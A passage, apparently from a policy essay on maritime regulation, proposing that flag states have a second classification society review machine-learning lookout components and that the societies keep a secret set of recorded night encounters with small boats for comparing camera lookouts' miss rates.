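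The Code leaves the flag state to decide what expertise risk assessors need. A flag state with no machine-learning specialist may not know what to require, and will probably ask its classification society. It could instead have a second society review the learned component whenever the first has advised on the design. The extra fee would be small for a ship that costs tens of millions of dollars. The societies' association could also record several thousand night encounters with small boats, keep the recordings secret from makers, and test every camera lookout on them. Flag states could then compare miss rates across products that they now examine one ship at a time.
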